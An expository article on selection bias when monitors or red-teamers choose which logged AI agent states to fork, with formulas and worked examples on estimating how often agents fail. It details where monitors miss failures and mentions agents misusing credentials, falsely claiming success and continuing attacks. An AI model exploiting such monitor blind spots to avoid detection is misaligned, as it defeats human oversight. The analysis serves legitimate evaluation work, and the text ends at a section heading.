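# Selection bias when monitors or red-teamers choose which logged agent states to fork

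## Forking an agent from a saved state, and the failure rate one wants to know

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line or a booking system, to work through a task over many steps. Developers usually log those steps. An evaluator can restart the agent many times from a saved moment in the log and count how often it goes on to do something harmful, such as deleting a database or using a password that nobody gave it. This gives a failure rate only for the moments the evaluator restarted from. If a monitor or a person picked those moments because they looked suspicious or alarming, the agent will probably fail more often from them than it does in everyday use. Statisticians call this kind of error selection bias, meaning that the way someone chose the cases distorts an estimate meant for the whole population.

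### Runs, logged states and forks

A *run* is one attempt by an agent at a task, from first instruction to end. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls a run a "trial" and its full record a "transcript". What an agent writes in the transcript can differ from the actual outcome, as when it says it has booked a flight but the database contains no reservation. A failure here is any action or outcome that the evaluator has defined beforehand and can check for.

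A *logged state* is a saved moment in a run. It holds the context so far (instructions, the agent's messages and reasoning, and tool outputs) and, where available, the state of the files and tools at that moment. All of these must come from the same point in the run. *SPROUT* (2026), a training method for software agents, treats a turn as restorable only if the system saved the files after all of that turn's tool calls had finished and can recover the conversation through the last tool output. Otherwise, the agent might resume with an edit in its context that is missing from its files, a situation that never occurred in the run.

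A *fork* is a fresh continuation of the agent started from a logged state. In *Planarian* (2026), a system for managing agent state, a rollback returns the environment to an earlier point, while a fork opens a new branch and leaves the old one intact. An evaluator can therefore start fifty forks from one state without their disturbing one another. The forks will not all end alike, because a language model normally chooses its words partly at random. The *original continuation*, which is what the agent did after that state in the recorded run, is another random draw from that state.

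If nobody saved the files, an evaluator can sometimes rebuild them. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, re-executed a coding agent's recorded commands in a fresh container. After every step they compared the new tool output and the changed files with the record, and dropped the run at the first mismatch. They then gave the agent the recorded messages, with nothing added, and let it continue with its remaining step budget.

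A *chooser* is whoever or whatever decides which states to fork. It can be a monitor, a red-teamer, or a model that picks states for an audit. A *monitor* is an automated system, often another language model, that reads runs and *flags* those that look suspicious. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the monitor OpenAI uses on its internal coding agents reads the whole conversation, including reasoning and tool calls, and covers more than 99.9% of traffic. A *red-teamer* is a person or model that tries to make a system fail, and so looks for moments where failure seems close. For the audits in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) had a language model rank the points at which to cut real coding sessions, and took the top-ranked one. Their judges scored only what the agent did after the cut, so that misbehaviour already in the log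 did not count against the continuation.

### Why evaluators restart midway

Serious failures are rare, so fresh runs seldom show them. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) points out that an evaluator who runs an agent from the start needs at least 1/ε runs to be confident that it fails less often than some rate ε. One agent in that paper, a simulated humanoid that had to stay on its feet, fell about once in 110,000 episodes, after training for 300,000. Rates that low still matter when many people use a system. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) warns that a model can look safe in a small beta test and yet reveal dangerous information somewhere among billions of requests. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) notes that when an event is rare enough, direct sampling will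 almost certainly estimate its probability as zero.

Finding a failure takes far fewer episodes when the agent starts in a situation where failure is likely. Uesato and colleagues trained a predictor on data from earlier, less capable versions of each agent and used it to pick difficult starting conditions. The median number of episodes needed to find one failure fell from 110,000 to 33 for the humanoid and from 1,000 to 5 for a simulated racing car. These episodes began from initial conditions rather than states saved partway through a run, but forking from saved states reduces the number of episodes for the same reason.

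For language-model agents, the measured gains are more modest. Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor (2026), in *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation*, tested customer-service agents on airline, retail and telecom tasks with a budget of twelve conversations per task. Twelve fresh runs produced 13.6 failures per 100,000 tokens (the word fragments a model generates). Eight fresh runs plus four forks, from moments that a language model judged pivotal, produced 15.1, since a fork does not have to regenerate the opening of the conversation. But the failures came from slightly fewer tasks, 75 on average instead of 78. Both numbers beat the fresh runs only when the forks also received deliberately unusual user replies, which produced 16.2 failures per 100,000 tokens across 81 tasks. These agents failed at least once on most tasks, so the saving may well be larger where failures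 are rare. But forks narrow the search, because they can only explore situations that some recorded run had already reached.

Cost aside, forking is useful because reading a log is a poor way to judge how much danger the agent was in. Shen and colleagues took 47 failed runs of a coding agent and forked each at many points, about 331 forks per run, to trace how its chance of success changed. They then asked four leading language models to read the same logs and mark the first mistake. Of the 95 distinct steps they tested, 64 showed no drop in the agent's chance of success.

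The same idea underlies multilevel splitting, which *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces to work by Kahn and Harris in 1951. One estimates the chance of reaching an intermediate stage, restarts from states at that stage to estimate the chance of getting from there to the rare event, and multiplies the two. There can be many stages. A version adapted to language models in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) produced fewer estimates of zero. The multiplication is essential because forks from an alarming state can be used to estimate the chance of failure once the agent is there, but not how often the agent gets there in ordinary use.

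### Two probabilities and two failure rates

The *failure probability* of a state s, written *p(s)*, is the chance that a fork from s ends in the failure of interest. Shen and colleagues define the probability that the agent succeeds when it resumes from a given point with its remaining budget. When the failure of interest is failing the task, p(s) is one minus that probability. The value of p(s) depends on the agent and its set-up, so a new model, different tools or a longer budget will generally change it.

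An evaluator estimates p(s) by the fraction of forks from s that fail, which is imprecise when there are few forks. With 8 forks, a state whose true p(s) is 0.10 will show no failures 43% of the time. Shen and colleagues began with 8 forks at each point and increased this to as many as 32 where the largest drop seemed to be. The original continuation is even weaker evidence because it is a single sample. Anthropic replayed a recorded incident in which one of its models had called off an attack, and found that the model continued the attack in most replays.

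The *selection probability* *π(s)* is the chance that the chooser picks state s for forking. Because π(s) depends on how the state looks to the chooser and p(s) depends on what the agent would do next, the correlation between them may be strong, weak or close to zero.

The *overall failure rate* is the share of all runs in actual use that end in the failure. Suppose that every run contributes exactly one state, saved at a fixed checkpoint, and that no run has failed before the checkpoint. Then the overall failure rate is the plain average of p(s) over all N runs:

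overall failure rate = Σ p(s) ÷ N

Both conditions matter. If long runs contributed more states than short ones, they would count for more in the average, and if some runs had already failed, forks started afterwards would miss those failures. The same link appears in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026), where the chance of a failure given the text so far, taken before the model has produced its first word, is the rate being estimated.

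The *selected-state failure rate* is the average of p(s) over the states that the chooser picked. When there are many states, it comes close to an average in which each state counts in proportion to its selection probability:

selected-state failure rate ≈ Σ π(s) p(s) ÷ Σ π(s)

If π(s) is the same for every state, the two rates agree. To see how they can come apart, split the runs by whether the monitor flagged them:

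overall failure rate = (share flagged × failure rate among flagged) + (share unflagged × failure rate among unflagged)

This is exact for any monitor, good or useless. The logs give the shares of flagged and unflagged runs, and forks from flagged states give the failure rate among flagged runs. The failure rate among unflagged runs has to come from somewhere else, and unflagged runs are often the vast majority. When Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts in 2026 for signs that its models had reached the internet during tests, the first automated scan flagged 9.2 million, or 1.9%. If, for illustration, a monitor flags that share of runs, and the agent fails in 5% of flagged runs and 0.1% of unflagged ones, each group contributes a little under 0.1 percentage points to the overall rate. An evaluator who forked only flagged states would miss about half of the failures, even though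 flagged runs fail fifty times as often.

Which failure rate someone needs depends on what they want to do. Uesato and colleagues distinguish *failure search*, finding a case in which the agent fails, from *risk estimation*, working out how often it fails. A developer who is debugging needs failure search. Average pass rates are of limited help because, as the UK's AI Security Institute observes of its own tests, they show how often agents fail but not why. A state from which the agent fails one time in five is far more useful, because the developer can reproduce the failure, look at what leads up to it, and fork the same state again after a repair. *RESCUE* (2026), a method for robots, restores saved moments of a run and continues from them under different interventions to judge whether a monitor's alarm is worth acting on. This requires comparing what happens next from the same moment,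 which can be done without knowing how common that moment is.

Someone forecasting harm to decide whether to release an agent, or how many incidents to staff for, needs the overall failure rate. Yang and colleagues say of red-teaming that finding an input that makes a model fail does not establish how often it fails. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, similarly distinguish stress-testing from estimating how often failures occur in use. They estimate frequency by replaying a random sample of logged conversations.

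### A population of 100,000 runs

An invented example lets us compare estimates with a known truth. Suppose a company's coding agent completes 100,000 runs, and each run contributes one candidate state, taken from a fixed checkpoint before anything has failed. The failure of interest is that the agent pushes its work using a colleague's credential, a situation Lim and Neo set up in their audits. In 1,000 runs the state is *visibly risky*, meaning that the agent's own credential has just stopped working and the agent has noted in its reasoning that a colleague's is in a nearby file. In another 1,000 the state is *quietly risky*, meaning that the agent has loaded the same file among many others without commenting on it. The remaining 98,000 states are *ordinary*. The chooser is a monitor, and the evaluators fork every state it flags.

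| Kind of state | Number of states | p(s) | π(s) | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visibly risky | 1,000 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 200 |
| Quietly risky | 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 100 |
| Ordinary | 98,000 | 0.0005 | 0.01 | 49 |
| All | 100,000 | | | 349 |

The overall failure rate is 349 in 100,000, or 0.349%. This rate does not depend on the selection probabilities, because choosing which states to fork does not change how often the agent fails.

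Forking from risky states produces failures in far fewer runs than starting fresh. About one fresh run in 287 fails, so a test of 100 fresh runs would show no failures about 70% of the time. Forks from visibly risky states fail one time in five. Suppose the company has a repair that halves p(s) at every state and wants to confirm that it works. With the usual 5% significance level and 80% chance of detecting the difference, it would need roughly 13,400 fresh runs of each version, or about 200 forks of each from visibly risky states.

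But a repair might work only on the kind of state the company tested. If it halves p(s) for visibly risky states alone, the failure rate in the forks will fall by the same amount, from 20% to 10%, but the overall failure rate will fall only from 0.349% to 0.249%. Quietly risky and ordinary states account for 149 of the original 349 failures, and the monitor flags just one in a hundred of them.

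## How a flag shifts the average: the covariance between being chosen and failing

Suppose the evaluators in this example fork every flagged state many times and average the results. The monitor flags 1,890 of the 100,000 states, and the agent fails in 9.60% of the forks. That is more than 27 times the overall failure rate of 0.349%.

Multiplying 9.60% by the share of states flagged, 1.89%, overcorrects. The product, 0.181%, is 48% too low because it leaves out failures from unflagged states.

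| Kind of state | States flagged | Expected failures, flagged | Expected failures, unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibly risky | 900 | 180 | 20 |
| Quietly risky | 10 | 1 | 99 |
| Ordinary | 980 | 0.5 | 48.5 |
| All | 1,890 | 181.5 | 167.5 |

So the same forks can produce an estimate that is far too high or about half the true value, depending on how the evaluator uses them. Most of the missing failures come from the quietly risky states, which make up 1% of the population. *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (2026) makes the same point about text classifiers, that measurements made with a classifier will be biased if its errors are concentrated in one part of a rare class.

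The omission can be much larger than half. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) manually reviewed computer-generated conversations with a deployed food-ordering agent. In one batch of 100, they confirmed 23 distinct defects, but the agent's automatic quality gate had flagged none of the conversations. With no flags there is nothing to fork, and any estimate multiplied by the flag rate is zero.

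The unadjusted flag rate is also a poor estimate of the failure rate. In the example it is 1.89%, over five times the true rate of 0.349%. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the limits of an assignment, corrects for a judge that flags too much by using the judge's sensitivity (the share of real violations it flags) and specificity (the share of clean runs it does not flag). The same correction would recover the true rate here, given the correct values. But the monitor's sensitivity, 52%, depends on how many failures it missed, and that number cannot be estimated from forks of flagged states.

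### Deriving the gap

Write E[·] for the plain average over all N states. Then E[p] is the overall failure rate, and E[π] is the average selection probability, which is also the share of states one expects the monitor to flag. Dividing the top and bottom of Σ π(s) p(s) ÷ Σ π(s) by N turns both sums into averages:

selected-state failure rate ≈ E[πp] ÷ E[π]

Now subtract the overall failure rate and put everything over E[π]:

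gap ≈ E[πp] ÷ E[π] − E[p] = (E[πp] − E[π] E[p]) ÷ E[π]

The expression in brackets is the definition of the covariance of π and p, so

gap ≈ Cov(π, p) ÷ E[π]

Suppose we draw one state at random, let the monitor decide whether to flag it, and fork it once. E[πp] is the chance that the monitor flags the state and the fork fails. E[π] E[p] is what that chance would be if flagging were unrelated to failing. The covariance is the first minus the second. In the example, we expect 181.5 flagged failures per 100,000 states, but would expect only 6.6 if flagging were unrelated to failing, so the covariance is 174.9 per 100,000, or 0.00175.

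Dividing by E[π] spreads this excess over the flagged states alone. Since E[π] is 0.0189, the gap is 0.00175 ÷ 0.0189, or about 9.25 percentage points, and adding the true 0.349% gives back 9.60%. A small covariance can therefore produce a large gap. When the monitor flags one state in fifty, dividing by E[π] multiplies the covariance by fifty.

Survey researchers have used this formula for decades to study people who do not answer questionnaires. *Working with Response Probabilities* (Bethlehem, 2020) splits the covariance into a correlation, the spread of the response probabilities and the spread of the answers. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (Pan and Pan, 2026) derives the same result for evaluations that keep only the questions a model answered correctly.

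### When the gap is zero or negative

The gap is zero when π(s) is the same for every state, when p(s) is the same for every state, or when both vary but are uncorrelated. In the example, a monitor that flagged 1.89% of each kind of state would select 1,890 states with an average p of 0.349%, which equals the average over all states.

A monitor can provide useful information about failure even when its flags are almost uncorrelated with it. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026), one monitor was fairly good at ranking failed runs above healthy ones across 1,882 runs. But with a 5% alarm budget, it detected 4.8% of the failures, about what flagging at random would achieve. Most of the failed runs ended within three steps of when the trouble began, so the monitor had little evidence to use. A failure rate computed from the flagged runs would have been roughly correct,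 but nobody could have known this from those runs alone.

Naagarajan and Streif (2026) report in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* that failing runs tend to be longer. A monitor that flagged runs only for being long would therefore produce a positive gap, even if it detected nothing dangerous in them.

The gap is negative when the monitor tends to flag states that are safer than average. Suppose 5,000 of the ordinary states are noisy, meaning a build has failed, the screen is full of error messages, and the agent is retrying. Their p(s) is still 0.05%. If a monitor flags 90% of these and 0.1% of everything else, it flags 4,595 states with an average p(s) of 0.057%, which makes the agent look about six times safer than it is.

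When failures are rare, a negative gap is always small in percentage points, because a failure rate cannot fall below zero. Here it can be no larger than 0.349 points, while a positive gap can be many points. But a negative gap is probably worse when deciding whether to release an agent, because it makes the agent look safer than it is.

The sign of the gap also depends on which failure the evaluator counts. Tourangeau (2021), in *Science and survey management*, stresses that nonresponse bias is a property of a particular estimate, not of a survey as a whole. In a reanalysis of more than 900 bias estimates from 59 studies, Tourangeau and a colleague found that differences between studies accounted for only 21 to 40% of the variation, and the rest was between estimates within the same study. The same set of flagged states could likewise overstate how often an agent misuses credentials and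 understate how often it deletes files.

### Stricter, noisier and narrower monitors

The size of the gap depends heavily on what makes the monitor raise a flag. The table uses the same 100,000 states, with the same true rate of 0.349%, and changes only the selection probabilities. These are listed for visibly risky, quietly risky and ordinary states, in that order.

| Monitor | π(s) | States flagged | Average p of flagged states | Average p × flag rate |
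|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90, 0.01, 0.01 | 1,890 | 9.60% | 0.181% |
| Stricter threshold | 0.60, 0.001, 0.001 | 699 | 17.2% | 0.120% |
| Noisier | 0.90, 0.10, 0.10 | 10,800 | 1.80% | 0.195% |
| Keyed to quiet risk | 0.01, 0.90, 0.01 | 1,890 | 4.89% | 0.092% |

Raising the threshold makes both errors worse. The covariance falls by a third because the monitor misses more of the visibly risky states, but the average selection probability falls by almost two thirds, so the gap between the flagged and population failure rates widens. Flagged states now fail 49 times as often as the population, and multiplying their failure rate by the flag rate underestimates the population rate by 66%.

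Anthropic's search for signs of internet access shows the tradeoff in choosing a threshold. Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in a set of transcripts that an earlier search had missed. A later, broad scan flagged 1.9% of transcripts and picked up all four incidents. A broader scan misses fewer incidents, but the average transcript it flags is less alarming.

Noise works the same way. Flagging a tenth of the harmless states barely changes the covariance but raises the flag rate almost sixfold, which lowers the flagged average to 1.80%. So the better a monitor is at its job, the more its flagged average exceeds the overall failure rate.

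In *trajectory-judge* (2026), a judge that looked only at outcomes flagged 84% of runs with what the paper calls loud faults, 45% of those with silent faults, and 33% of clean runs. If 5% of all runs had faults, about 9% of the flagged runs would have them, less than double the true rate. The same model, told to check every step, caught 77% of the silent faults and flagged none of 100 clean runs. At that rate, every flagged run would be faulty, which is 20 times the true rate. But 100 clean runs is a small sample, and if the false-alarm rate were at the top of its confidence interval, the fault rate among flagged runs would be 11 times the true rate. The judges were detecting faults already in the runs, so these figures are not averages of p(s), but the arithmetic is the same.

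The last row of the table describes a monitor that looks for loaded credential files and ignores what the agent writes about them. It flags the same number of states as the original monitor, but the average p is about half as large. An evaluator who had only the two flag counts would have no reason to expect this difference.

Real monitors specialise in this way. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, the monitor caught every case of context corruption on a set of real runs, while a language-model judge caught 18% of those cases but every case of goal drift. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied agents that announce success after failing. Simple text classifiers found four to eight times as many of these cases as the best language-model judge for the same amount of human review. Two teams that used different tools to choose which states to fork could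 report very different failure rates for the same agent.

A monitor can also flag fewer kinds of problems than it notices. In 220 conversations with the food-ordering agent, Zhang and colleagues found that the judge had written a note about a suspected bug in 125. Of those notes, 114 described problems with the shopping cart or with confirming an order. None became a flag, because the developers had connected the gate only to crashes, missing replies and a few hard-coded checks. In an earlier set of 381 conversations, the gate did flag 121, and in all of them the agent had failed to reply. Someone who forked those 121 to learn how often the agent mishandles orders would mostly learn about conversations that hang. The selection probability depends on every step between the monitor's reading of a run and the list of states to fork, and a developer can change it by editing a few lines of code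 unrelated to the model.

### Why more logs do not help

With one fork from each of the 1,890 flagged states, a standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 8.3% to 10.9%. If the company collected a hundred times as many logs, it would have 189,000 flagged states and an interval from 9.47% to 9.74%. The true rate is 0.349% in both cases, so the extra data narrow the interval without reducing the bias.

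Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, explains this with an identity that holds for any sample, random or not:

sample average − population average = ρ × √((1 − f) ÷ f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population in the sample, σ is the standard deviation of the quantity of interest across the population, and ρ is the correlation between that quantity and a variable that is 1 for members of the sample and 0 for the rest of the population. The identity is the covariance formula with the monitor's actual flags in place of their probabilities. A 0-or-1 variable with average f has standard deviation √(f(1 − f)), and dividing this by f gives the middle term.

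In the example, ρ is about 0.58, the middle term is 7.2 and σ is 0.022, which multiply to the 9.25 points. None of the three changes if the company records more runs of the same agent with the same monitor. Running more forks from each flagged state does not help either, since it only makes the estimates of p(s) for those states more precise.

Random sampling works because it keeps ρ tiny. In a random sample, ρ is typically around 1 ÷ √N, or 0.003 for 100,000 states. As the population grows, this value shrinks, but the monitor's ρ stays at 0.58. The ratio of the monitor's error to the error of a random sample of the same size therefore grows with the square root of the population. Meng calls this the Law of Large Populations.

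Much smaller correlations can ruin a large sample. From a survey before the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated a ρ of about −0.005 for reporting an intention to vote for Donald Trump. With a correlation that small, answers from 2.3 million people are about as accurate as a random sample of 400. In *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) found that a survey on Facebook with about 250,000 responses a week overestimated first-dose COVID-19 vaccination by 17 percentage points in May 2021. In April, it was no more accurate than a random sample of ten people. A more carefully recruited panel of about 1,000 people tracked the official figures well.

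The flagged states in the example do even worse, with an error of 9.25 points. A single fork from a state picked at random can only show 0% or 100%, but its typical (root-mean-square) error is smaller, at about 5.9 points. Guessing zero without running any forks would be off by 0.35 points.

An evaluator can't estimate ρ from the flagged states alone and subtract the error, because those states contain no direct information about how flagged and unflagged states differ. Meng suggests borrowing ρ from similar cases where the truth later became known, such as past elections. An evaluator who had forked both flagged and randomly chosen states for an earlier version of the agent could try using ρ from that version. This would assume that the monitor's flags track the new version's failures about as closely as they tracked the old version's, but the new version may well fail where the old one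 did not.

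## What the chooser could see, and when the fork point is fixed

A monitor that watches an agent live can judge a state only by what has happened so far. Someone who reads finished logs also knows how each run ended, and this can influence which states they fork.

A *prefix-only* rule, like the monitor's in the running example, chooses a state using only the history up to that state. A *whole-run* rule also uses what the agent did afterwards. For example, a monitor flags a completed transcript, and an evaluator then goes back to an earlier checkpoint. A *known-failure* rule starts from a failed run and works backwards to a state before the failure.

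### Fresh forks and original continuations

If a fork restores everything that affects what the agent does next, its outcome depends only on the state and new random draws, whatever the reason for choosing that state. The share of fresh forks that fail is therefore an unbiased estimate of p(s) under all of these rules. The rules differ in the mix of states they choose.

Under the known-failure rule, an evaluator picks a state if its original continuation failed, which happens with probability p(s). So π(s) equals p(s), and the formula for the selected-state failure rate becomes

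selected-state failure rate ≈ E[p²] ÷ E[p]

In the running example, 349 runs fail: 200 from visibly risky states, 100 from quietly risky states and 49 from ordinary ones. One fork from each of these 349 states should produce 40 + 10 + 0.02 = 50.02 failures, a rate of 14.3%, about 41 times the overall failure rate of 0.349%. The difference between the two rates is Var(p) ÷ E[p], the covariance formula with p in place of π. A variance cannot be negative, so forking the states of failed runs never makes the agent look safer than it is, provided each run contributes one state from a checkpoint fixed in advance.

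The evaluator chose these 349 states because their original continuations all failed, so counting those continuations as data would give a failure rate of 100%.

The table compares the three rules. The whole-run monitor in it flags 90% of the runs that fail and 1% of the rest.

| Rule | Visibly risky states | Quietly risky states | Ordinary states | Failure rate, fresh forks | Failure rate, original continuations |
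|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix-only monitor | 900 | 10 | 980 | 9.60% | 9.60% |
| Whole-run monitor | 188 | 99 | 1,024 | 3.66% | 24.0% |
| Known failures | 200 | 100 | 49 | 14.3% | 100% |
| Every state | 1,000 | 1,000 | 98,000 | 0.349% | 0.349% |

Working back from failures finds 100 quietly risky states, while the prefix-only monitor flags 10. But hindsight misses most of the risky states, because 800 of the visibly risky runs and 900 of the quietly risky ones happened to end well.

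Under a prefix-only rule, an evaluator can count the original continuation as if it were another fresh fork. Under the other two rules, the evaluator has to leave it out, and including it can greatly distort the estimate when there are few forks. With eight fresh forks per state plus the original continuation, the estimate under the known-failure rule would be 23.9% instead of 14.3%. For an ordinary state, one failure in nine gives an estimated failure probability of 11%, when the true value is 0.05%.

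Evaluators can check for selection bias by comparing how often the original continuations and the forks fail. If the selection rule uses only the prefix and the forks fully restore the state, the two rates should be about the same. If the original continuations fail much more often, either knowledge of the outcome has leaked into the choice or the forks differ from the recorded runs in a way that affects the failure rate.

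Fork results can be biased in the same way. Suppose an evaluator forks each of the 1,000 quietly risky states once, keeps the 100 states whose fork failed, and forks those once more. The new forks will fail 10% of the time, but pooling both rounds for those 100 states gives a failure rate of 55%. If a design adds forks where the early ones look bad, the early forks at those points will overstate the danger on average, and the design has to account for this.

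### The step before a failure

Hindsight can also determine which step of a run an evaluator forks from. For example, if an agent takes up to ten steps, with an independent 1% chance of failing at each, and a failure ends the run, then about 9.6% of runs fail (1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096).

A chooser could instead take only the failed runs and fork each one from the state just before its failure. These forks fail at the next step 1% of the time, the same as forks from any other state, even though the next step in the log is always a failure. Over all remaining steps, they fail 5.4% of the time on average, compared with 9.6% for a fresh run, because fewer steps are left. So choosing the fork point by hindsight can make an agent look safer than it is, even when every chosen run failed.

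Real agents sometimes make a single decisive mistake, but it is hard to find by reading. Shen and colleagues had language models read failed coding runs, and only 7 of the models' 188 answers named the decisive step. Forking can reveal such a step because the failure rate jumps between the state before it and the state after it, but the ten-step run has no such jump.

Runs that ended well can also contain dangerous states, which an evaluator who forks only failed runs will never see. *FoE* (2026) examined reasoning models that work out several solutions to a problem in a row. It restored intermediate states and continued each one 100 times. Continuations from the first solution rarely went wrong, but those from later solutions did so more often, even when the recorded solution had reached the right answer. The risk was spread throughout these later solutions rather than concentrated in a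 few steps near the end.

Some methods choose states using both successes and failures. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) compares successful and failed runs of web agents on the same task and finds the last state they share before they diverge. This is a sensible way to find the choices that lead agents to fail, but it tends to leave out states that are almost always safe, because a state can qualify only if some run from it succeeded and another failed. In the running example, if the log held two continuations from every state and an evaluator kept the states where exactly one of them failed, fresh forks from those states would fail 13.7% of the time.

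*Thought Anchors* (2025) studies which sentences in a model's reasoning matter, using ten correct and ten incorrect solutions. It resamples the rest of the reasoning 100 times from each sentence, which gives a valid accuracy curve for each solution. An average over all twenty would be a poor measure of how often the model is right, because the paper deliberately chose equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions.

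### Rules that someone could apply live

In probability theory, a rule for choosing a moment in a process is a *stopping time* if someone watching live could decide at each step, without knowing what comes next, whether this is the moment. "The first state that the monitor flags" and "the third flagged state" are stopping times. "The last flagged state" is not, because the observer would need to know that no more flags are coming. "The state with the highest suspicion score in the run" and "two steps before the failure" also require knowledge of later steps, so they are not stopping times either.

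At a stopping time, the rest of the recorded run is a fair draw from the chosen state. This is generally false for other rules, and it is easy to go wrong even if the chooser never checks whether a run failed. Suppose a monitor has a 10% chance of flagging each state in the ten-step run, however dangerous the state is. About 63% of runs get at least one flag, and 6.2% of those go on to fail. Forks from the first flagged state also fail 6.2% of the time. Forks from the last flagged state fail 4.6% of the time, because the last flag tends to come late, when fewer steps remain.

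The first flag therefore gives a clean way to split up the overall failure rate:

overall failure rate = (share of runs that fail before their first flag) + (share of runs flagged before any failure × average p(s) at the first flag) + (share of runs that fail and never receive a flag)

The first term covers runs in which the monitor reacts too late. For example, the agent might push its work using a colleague's credential and then mention this in its summary, and the monitor flags the summary. A fork from that flag starts after the failure, so the evaluator has to look for the failure in the log. The term is zero if a failure always ends the run.

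Forks from first-flagged states estimate the average p(s) in the middle term, and the logs give the share it is multiplied by. In the ten-step run, the middle term is 0.628 × 6.2%, or 3.9%. The last term, which forks from flagged states cannot estimate, adds the 5.7% that brings the total to 9.6%.

### Several forks from one run

Evaluators often fork every flagged state, which gives too much weight to runs with many flags. Suppose that in the running example each of the 900 flagged visibly risky runs receives five flags, all before the agent decides whether to use the credential, and the other flagged runs still receive one each. The average p(s) over all 5,490 flagged states rises from 9.60% to 16.4%, although the agent's behavior has not changed. Adding up p(s) over the flagged states gives about 901 expected failures, but the flagged runs produce only about 181.5, and the whole population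 349.

This overcounts long runs, which usually have more chances to receive a flag. Averaging p(s) within each run first does not fully solve the problem, because the number of flags depends on how the run went. For instance, if a failure ends the run, runs that fail early collect fewer flags. Forking only at the first flag avoids the problem.

Forks of forks cause a similar error. Suppose an evaluator starts 50 forks from one state, and the monitor flags 10 of them partway through. The evaluator then replaces each of those 10 with 50 new forks from the point of the flag. Of these 500 new forks, 250 fail, and of the 40 forks that received no flag, 2 fail. Pooling all 540 forks gives a failure rate of 252/540, or 47%, which is too high because it counts each new fork as much as an original one. Each original fork should have a weight of 1/50, so each of the 50 forks that replace it should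 have a weight of 1/2,500. The estimate is then 250/2,500 + 2/50, or 14%.

### When multilevel splitting is unbiased

Multilevel splitting, which estimates the probability of a rare event through a series of intermediate stages, relies on this kind of weighting. Its estimates are unbiased if each choice of what to copy depends only on the past and the copies carry the right weights.

This is because the sum of each copy's weight times its p(s) stays the same on average throughout. Running the copies for a few more steps does not change that average, because p(s) is already the average of the failure probabilities that could follow. Copying a state ten times and giving each copy a tenth of the weight does not change the sum either. At the start, the sum is the overall failure rate. At the end, every p(s) is 0 or 1, so the sum is the combined weight of the runs that failed, which must therefore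 equal the overall failure rate on average.

In the simplest version, the evaluator fixes the stages in advance. In *adaptive* multilevel splitting, the runs themselves determine them. Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues (2015), in *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms*, describe the procedure for systems in which the next step depends only on the current state. It starts with many runs and a score that measures progress towards the rare event. It then repeats four steps:

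1. Record the highest score that each run reaches.
2. Set the threshold at the k-th lowest of these, and retire every run that never exceeds it.
3. Replace each retired run with a copy of a randomly chosen survivor, cut at the moment when the survivor first exceeded the threshold, and continue the copy with fresh randomness.
4. Multiply the weights of the survivors by the share of runs that survived, and give each copy the same weight as its parent.

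The threshold can be set from each run's highest score without hindsight, because checking whether the threshold is at most 7 only requires following each run until its score exceeds 7 or the run ends. Bréhier and colleagues call a threshold with this property a *stopping level*, and their proof depends on it. They also require each copy's weight to be its parent's weight divided by the parent's expected number of offspring. The procedure must finish, and either the number of rounds must have a fixed limit or the weights must always add up to one. Under these conditions the estimate is unbiased for any score and any number of runs.

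Small implementation mistakes can ruin this. Several runs can tie at the threshold, for example when a copy never gets beyond the score at which it started. The correct procedure retires all of them. Bréhier and colleagues tested a version that retired exactly one run each time. It estimated a probability of 1.4 in a trillion, when the true value was about 120 in a trillion. Another version, which also allowed copies of tied runs, estimated about 60. The correct procedure gave 120 or 121 in every configuration they tried.

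Ties were uncommon in their simulations and became rarer as the time steps got shorter. With agents, ties would probably be normal, because a language-model monitor that rates suspicion from 1 to 10 can produce only ten different scores, so many runs will share the same maximum.

An agent in a quietly risky state can fail without ever looking suspicious, so evaluators who use a monitor's score can also miss failures if they ignore retired runs. Bréhier and colleagues can ignore those runs when they estimate the probability of the rare event because the event lies beyond the highest threshold. Evaluators who use a monitor's score should instead let retired runs finish and count any failures using the weights the runs had when they were retired.

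Unbiased estimates are also only right on average, and a single one may be far too low. In one two-dimensional simulation, Bréhier and colleagues repeated the procedure 6 million times and obtained a mean of 130 in a trillion. Without the 1,000 largest estimates, the mean was 9.1 in a trillion. Someone who repeated it only a few hundred times would most likely get a number much too small and a confidence interval much too narrow, a problem known as "apparent bias". One way to detect it is to repeat the estimate with a different score, since the true answer does not depend on the score. If the confidence intervals do not overlap, there have been too few repetitions.

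Some related methods are not exactly unbiased. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) sets each threshold so that about a tenth of the current sample passes, then counts the chance of passing as one tenth. Adaptive methods of this type use the same sample to set the threshold and to measure how many pass, which introduces a small bias inversely proportional to the sample size. Wang and colleagues prove a bound that holds even if the evaluator decides when to stop after looking at the results, provided that the estimate at each level is not too high on average. But the bound only limits how far the estimate can exceed the truth, so it can support a claim that the failure rate is at least a given value but is little help in showing that failures are rare.

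The copies also have to come from the system under test. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* applies splitting to a model's internal activations, using a fitted approximation of their distribution. Its estimates are unbiased only to the extent that the approximation is accurate.

### Weighted copies of language-model text

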